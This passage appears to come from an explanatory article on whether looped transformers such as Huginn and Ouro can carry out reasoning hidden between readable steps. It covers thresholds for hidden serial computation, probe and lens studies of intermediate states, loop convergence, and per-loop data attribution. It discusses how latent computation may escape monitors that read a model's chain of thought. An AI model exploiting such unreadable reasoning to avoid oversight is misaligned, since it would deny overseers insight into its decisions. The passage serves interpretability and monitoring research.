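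It is less clear whether the extra loops would be useful. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only a small improvement and made training slower and less stable. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ouro gets worse when it runs for more loops than it did in training, while Huginn stays the same or improves. In experiments with a 318-million-parameter model, a plain looped design got worse at between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilized version trained successfully with up to 12. Each loop also adds computation to every token, so 100 loops would be slow and costly even if they helped. These results make it less likely that developers will immediately rush to hundreds of loops, but none comes from a model of Astra's size.

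Researchers also disagree about how much hidden computation is too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed that a model should count as reasoning mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 operations in sequence between readable steps. By his coarse count, GPT-3 performs about 400 in a forward pass, so a model like it could loop 250 times before reaching the limit. Geoffrey Irving considers this a poor criterion and puts the threshold in the hundreds, apparently of layers. Huginn at 64 loops would be within that range, but so would an ordinary model with a few hundred layers, so Irving's objection applies to depth whether or not it comes from looping.

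The equal-depth argument is also limited because two models of the same depth can learn different things. Any looped model is equivalent to some ordinary model with repeated weights, so the ordinary design can represent everything the looped one can, and more. However, training might reach a solution in one design but not in the other.

### The same depth, a different solution

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, compared the two designs on a task with a known answer at every step. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a circle of 16 numbered nodes, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. In one example, the links from node 3 lead in turn to 11, 6, 2 and 9, so the answer for four hops is 9. The looped model ran four layers eight times and had 3.2 million parameters, while the ordinary one had 32 separate layers and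 25.7 million. The researchers trained each model five times at each of three learning rates and counted how often it learned the task.

| Learning rate | Four layers run eight times | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary model can evidently represent a solution, but it learned one under fewer conditions than the looped model did. On a circle of 32 nodes, the looped model learned to make up to six hops in one of three runs, while the ordinary model never got past one hop. The number of loops mattered as well as the total depth. At the highest learning rate, no model with fewer than three loops learned the task. Looped models also had a different starting setup and a signal marking each loop, so shared weights may not explain the whole difference.

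The models also solved the task in different ways. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to read each node along the route. In the looped model, the nodes became readable one after another as the loops progressed, a pattern they call a staircase. In an ordinary model that had learned the task, the probes could not read any node after the starting node of a four-hop route in the first 25 layers. The three intermediate nodes and the answer all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

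The number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the model had. With 16 loops of two layers, the model usually made about one hop per loop and finished an eight-hop route by loop 12. With four loops of eight layers, it made several hops in each loop. A loop therefore isn't a fixed unit of reasoning, even in this simple task.

To test whether the model used these intermediate results, Sesodia and colleagues ran it on two prompts with the same circle but different starting points. They copied the state from one run into the other partway through and let the remaining loops finish. In two of three trained models, the answer always followed the copied state if they copied it after the second loop or later. In the third, this was true only from the sixth loop. When they copied a state from a different circle, only one of five trained models continued correctly along the new circle's links.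 The state seems to carry more than the current position.

This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Shared weights made the intermediate steps easier to read, but they also helped the model learn the kind of long sequential computation that critics fear, which an ordinary model of equal depth often failed to learn. The models were tiny, and the training data included every route length, so language models may behave differently.

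### Reading the state between loops

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the first detailed attempt to read Huginn's intermediate results, reported much less tidy results. The researchers gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer immediately. They ran 16 loops, or 68 layers in all, and decoded the state after every layer with both the logit lens and a coda lens, which first runs the state through Huginn's two final layers.

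The results depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", but the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the coda lens gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification", while the logit lens gave mostly digits. This is possibly because the fourth layer's output has to serve both the next loop and the final layers, so it may need a different form. A researcher who used only one lens could easily miss the information in a layer.

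Lu and colleagues then looked for a hidden chain of thought in 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, 6 should become prominent before 7 if the model works in order. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the early loops, and the final answer ranked higher than the intermediate one. In most examples, the order reversed at around the sixth loop. This might mean the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate it.

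More loops didn't make up for the lack of written reasoning either. Without it, Huginn's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256, a depth of 1,028 layers. With written reasoning and 64 loops, it reached 24.9% under the same strict scoring. So greatly increasing Huginn's serial depth did not greatly increase its hidden reasoning. But Huginn is a weak model that answered only 19% of the simpler arithmetic problems correctly, so a more capable model might use its loops better.

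Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found a staircase and Lu and colleagues did not. First, they used trained probes, which can find information that a lens misses. In their models, the logit lens followed every hop in only one trained model for each number of loops. Second, Huginn's training may matter, because the number of loops changed at every training step and the training signal passed back through only the last eight loops. A model can't easily assign one reasoning step to each loop if it has no information about how many loops remain.

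Training with a variable number of loops could also make states more readable, since any loop may be the last and must leave a usable prediction. Later informal projects found that Huginn's states could be decoded after each loop. In tests of Ouro-2.6B, the most likely token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could focus on the few tokens where the prediction changed, although many of those changes affected only the phrasing.

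Such readings are much less informative than a chain of thought. One token per loop may show that an answer changed without showing why. The readings can also miss information that the model carries forward, because the next loop receives the whole vector rather than the decoded token. In an ordinary chain of thought, later forward passes at least take the written tokens as input.

### When the loops settle down

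If a model's state keeps changing in new ways, researchers have to explain each loop separately. Blayney and colleagues tested whether this happens in Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a version of Llama with added loops. They ran the models on 256 maths questions and compared the state at every loop with the state after 128 loops. All except Ouro quickly approached a stable pattern.

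The pattern is a cycle rather than a single unchanging vector. In a block of four layers, the state might move from A to B, C and D and then back to A, with each layer producing nearly the same result as in the previous loop. If the state at the end of the loop stops changing from one loop to the next, so must the state after each layer within it. Blayney and colleagues also proved that attention patterns settle as the states do, because every loop computes them with the same weights.

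Within each loop, the layers often went through stages like those an ordinary transformer goes through once. In Ouro and Parcae, the spread of attention across tokens resembled the pattern in a comparable ordinary model and repeated on every pass. Probes recovered the meaning of the text best around the middle of a loop, and the logit lens predicted answers best near its end. In Ouro's later loops, the first layers moved the state away from an output-ready form, and the last layers brought it back. Huginn's attention matched no known pattern from ordinary models, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its unusually frequent normalization.

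Whether a model settles depends partly on its design. Leaving out the nonlinear part, one loop of a model such as Parcae amounts to

new state = A × old state + B × input

ρ is the largest factor per loop by which repeated multiplication by A stretches a vector in the long run. If ρ is below 1, the influence of the starting state fades. At ρ = 0.25, a difference in starting state shrinks to about 0.1% of its original size after five loops, while at ρ = 1 it doesn't shrink. In the looped version of Llama, ρ was 0.48.

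Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small versions of Parcae that differed only in ρ. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the stages stayed the same up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the stages drifted when the model ran more loops than it had in training, and its predictions got worse.

A model that settles should be easier to explain, because a description of one late loop also covers those that follow. Errors in the description may also stay small. If each loop adds the same amount of error and multiplies earlier errors by 0.48, the total never exceeds about 1.9 times the error from one loop. This calculation ignores the nonlinear part, which could behave differently. Once the state has settled, further loops add almost nothing to the computation, so the reasoning that matters most has to happen while the state is still changing.

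### One set of weights, many states

The clearest advantage of looping for interpretability is that adding loops doesn't add weights. Huginn has eight layers of heads and neurons whether it runs for four loops or 64. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, so there are 22 layers of neurons to describe instead of 44, and each neuron writes in the same direction on both passes. A good description of a neuron's output should therefore apply to every loop, although the neuron may respond to different things as the state changes. A single transcoder could also work for every loop, but it would have to be trained on inputs from all of them.

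Shared weights make it harder to tell when something the model learned has its effect. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, address this for training data. Existing methods estimate how much a training example helped or harmed a prediction and give a single score. Their method splits the score by loop:

total influence = influence in loop 1 + influence in loop 2 + … + influence in loop T

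An example that contributes +3 in early loops and −3 in late ones has a total influence of zero, but it may still have mattered a great deal. In a looped language model with 330 million parameters, influence grew roughly geometrically from loop to loop. The importance of the same weights therefore changed greatly from one loop to the next, which an explanation of the weights alone would not show.

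Even a complete description of the repeated block would not provide a short explanation of a long computation. A simple analogy is the arithmetic rule that halves a whole number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way. Someone who knows the rule can calculate every step, but the rule doesn't give them a shorter account of why the sequence took that course.

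A researcher tracing one of Huginn's answers at 64 loops has to follow 260 layers' worth of intermediate states, although only eight layers have their own weights. Small gaps in the explanation of each loop would still compound, as they do across separate layers.

A looped model can be explained briefly when its trajectory follows a regular pattern. For some of the models that Sesodia and colleagues trained, "follow one link per loop" describes most of the computation, and their interventions support this description. They could look for that pattern because they knew the correct node at every step. Ordinary text doesn't come with known intermediate answers, and they leave open whether the staircase pattern forms there.
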